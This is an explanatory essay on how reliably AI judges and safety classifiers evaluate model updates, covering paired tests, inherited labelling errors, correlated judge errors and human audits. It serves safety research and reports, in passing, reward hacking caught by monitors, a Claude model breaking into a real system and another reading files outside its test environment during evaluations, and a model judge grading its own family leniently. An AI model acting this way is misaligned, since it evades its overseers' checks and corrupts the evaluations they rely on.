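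A paired test uses the prompts on which exactly one of the two models fails. In the standard exact version, McNemar's test, each of these prompts is like a fair coin toss if the models are equally safe. Suppose only the new model fails on 14 prompts and only the old one fails on 4. The chance of at least 14 heads in 18 fair tosses is 1.5%, so this result is good evidence that the new model is worse on this kind of prompt.

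An update can pass McNemar's test and still bring back old failures. If a new model fixes 20 prompts and breaks 12 others, its total score improves and the test result is no reason to block it. Han and colleagues designed SURE with such updates in mind, so the paired counts in its record matter as much as the test result.

An outdated judge can hide a real decline. If it misses 6 of the new model's 14 failures, the count becomes 8 against 4, and the chance of a result at least that lopsided is 19%, so the developer would no longer have good evidence against the update. The test can show whether this judge finds more failures in the new model on these prompts, but not whether its labels are right or whether the prompts cover new kinds of harm.

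Han and colleagues tried SURE on 10 pairs of models with 12 single-judge set-ups, and the exact test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. The choice of test hardly mattered, since other paired tests agreed with the default in 95 of 96 comparisons. Depending on the pair, between 0 and 11 of the 12 judges blocked the update. All or nearly all the judges agreed at both ends of that range, so it does not show how often they disagreed about the same update. The human check is more informative because it showed that some judges were stable but uninformative. Five people labelled 300 cases for this check and agreed closely with one another.

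In the study of coding agents, Li compared release decisions based on a judge with those based on software tests. They differed in 11 of 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge found an improvement that the tests could not confirm, and in three it missed one that the tests confirmed. None of the new versions was clearly worse than its predecessor, so the study could not show how often a judge would approve a clear decline.

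### Evaluators trained on AI labels

An evaluator trained on an older evaluator's labels learns the older one's mistakes, so the losses can build up over several generations. Suppose the first judge catches 60% of the cases of a new harm, and its successor learns to catch 90% of those but none that the first judge missed. The successor then catches 54% of all cases, and a third judge trained on the second in the same way catches 49%. Training partly averages out random labelling mistakes, but not consistent ones.

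*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier for model answers that applied a consistent pattern in its training labels too broadly. To reduce false alarms, its developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe examples. False alarms halved, but sensitivity fell by 17 points because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe.

For a later version of the data, the developers generated pairs of examples and had an independent judge check both labels. This removes some mistakes, but not those the judge also makes. Existing benchmarks are an imperfect alternative. When the developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the classifier, they attributed 19.4% of them to wrong benchmark labels.

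Some developers require several judges to agree before they keep an example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence such agreement provides. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. On a safety dataset, they were equivalent to only 2.9 independent judges.

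Human review gives better protection. For *DreamGuard* (2026), a classifier that checks AI agents' actions, GPT-5.1 proposed labels where the source data had no reliable ones, and two people independently reviewed its proposals. Developers can also limit what the AI labels can change. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked out the words that made a prompt safe or unsafe, but the verdict those words had to explain came from existing trusted labels.

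### What Anthropic has reported about its automated checks

Anthropic relies on automated judges at more than one stage of training. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it says that it monitors reinforcement learning and filters fine-tuning data with the same tools. In a test on known cases of reward hacking, where a model earns reward in an unintended way, the monitoring detected about 90% of the cases often enough to rate them as severe.

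In a later search, Anthropic (2026) used an AI agent to find cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access, which produced about 141,000 transcripts to scan. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that external evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught these incidents and a milder one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. A developer that uses its own models as judges may therefore get scores that are too favourable.

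Human review of an automated search can also be too narrow. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, most from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attack tests. Staff read all 62 of the others and a random 30 from the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because staff read only flagged transcripts, they could not tell how much harmful content the search had missed.

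### The case for keeping a judge fixed

A fixed judge lets other people repeat a measurement, and it prevents a developer from adjusting the judge to favor a new model. If the judge weren't fixed, a developer who got a bad score could revise the judge's prompt until the score improved, perhaps sincerely believing that each revision corrected a mistake.

*TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, fixed its judge's model, prompt and output fields before running the tests or collecting human labels, so the labels could not influence the judge they were meant to check. However, this also meant that nobody could correct a faulty prompt until the tests were over. Before fixing these settings, the researchers tried the judge on 11 constructed cases, and it never cleared a violation in 110 verdicts. This suggests that the judge catches obvious violations, but a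 judge that called everything a violation would have produced the same result.

*CheckerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write bug-finding programs, uses Claude Opus 5 as the judge at several stages. The first valid verdict stands, so developers cannot repeat a judgment until they like the result. The judge also cannot overrule a failed software test.

A fixed judge's verdicts can still change between runs, even at temperature 0. Zhang and Yang also warn that a hosted model's weights may change even if its version name stays the same. A developer who needs a judge to stay fixed should therefore keep a copy of the weights where possible.

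### Keeping one judge out of training

If a judge plays no part in training, the model is not directly rewarded for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its training monitors, alignment audits or deployment monitors. When one of these finds a problem, staff build a separate test to develop a fix, and they take the training data for the fix from a source separate from both.

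This separation is hard to maintain. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error let reward code read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Using the monitoring tools to filter fine-tuning data also lets them influence the model, though less than using them as a reward would. A judge used repeatedly to choose among candidate models has a similar influence, even if it never supplies a reward.

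### Using judges from different model families

Judges from different model families make less similar mistakes, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of activation classifiers, built from 15 open models, on true and false claims. With one type of classifier, pairing different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less accurate partner could cancel out the benefit of lower correlation.

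Hossain and colleagues found even more overlap in the errors of leading models. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average error correlation of 0.60, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six leading models and five smaller open ones was equivalent to 3.1, and its majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three. Mixing models of different ability may therefore help more than mixing models from different companies, though the difference in accuracy is small for a sample of this size.

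This matches two earlier findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same company, and also when each is accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. A developer that chooses the best judge from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects.

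Judges can also share a bias towards particular models. Li analysed 15 published evaluators of web agents and found that all 15 accepted failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. Software tests, like those in *CheckerBench*, are less likely to share such a bias, but they exist for few kinds of harm.

### Human audits

Regular human audits can find errors that all the judges share, provided that people also check outputs the judges passed. It is best to start before the model trains against the judge, so that the developer has a chance to correct the judge first. In the earlier example, the judge misses about 40 harmful outputs in every 1,000 both before and after training, so finding them takes the same amount of labelling at either point.

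Audits depend on people who can recognise the harm. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that models already outperform the expert graders on some benchmarks. For difficult technical material, auditors may need to test whether instructions work rather than judge them by how convincing they look.

### Stating where a judge is valid

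A developer can also state which models and outputs a judge has been validated on. Anthropic (2025) did something similar for a whole risk assessment. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, the company set conditions for applying the assessment to later models, and concluded that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

The statement for a judge should list the generators, output types and definition of harm used in validation, and give the measured sensitivity and specificity. It should also list the changes that require a new check, such as a switch to a reasoning model or a revised content policy. The developer could then keep the old judge for comparisons within its validated range, but would need new human labels before using it to approve a model outside that range.
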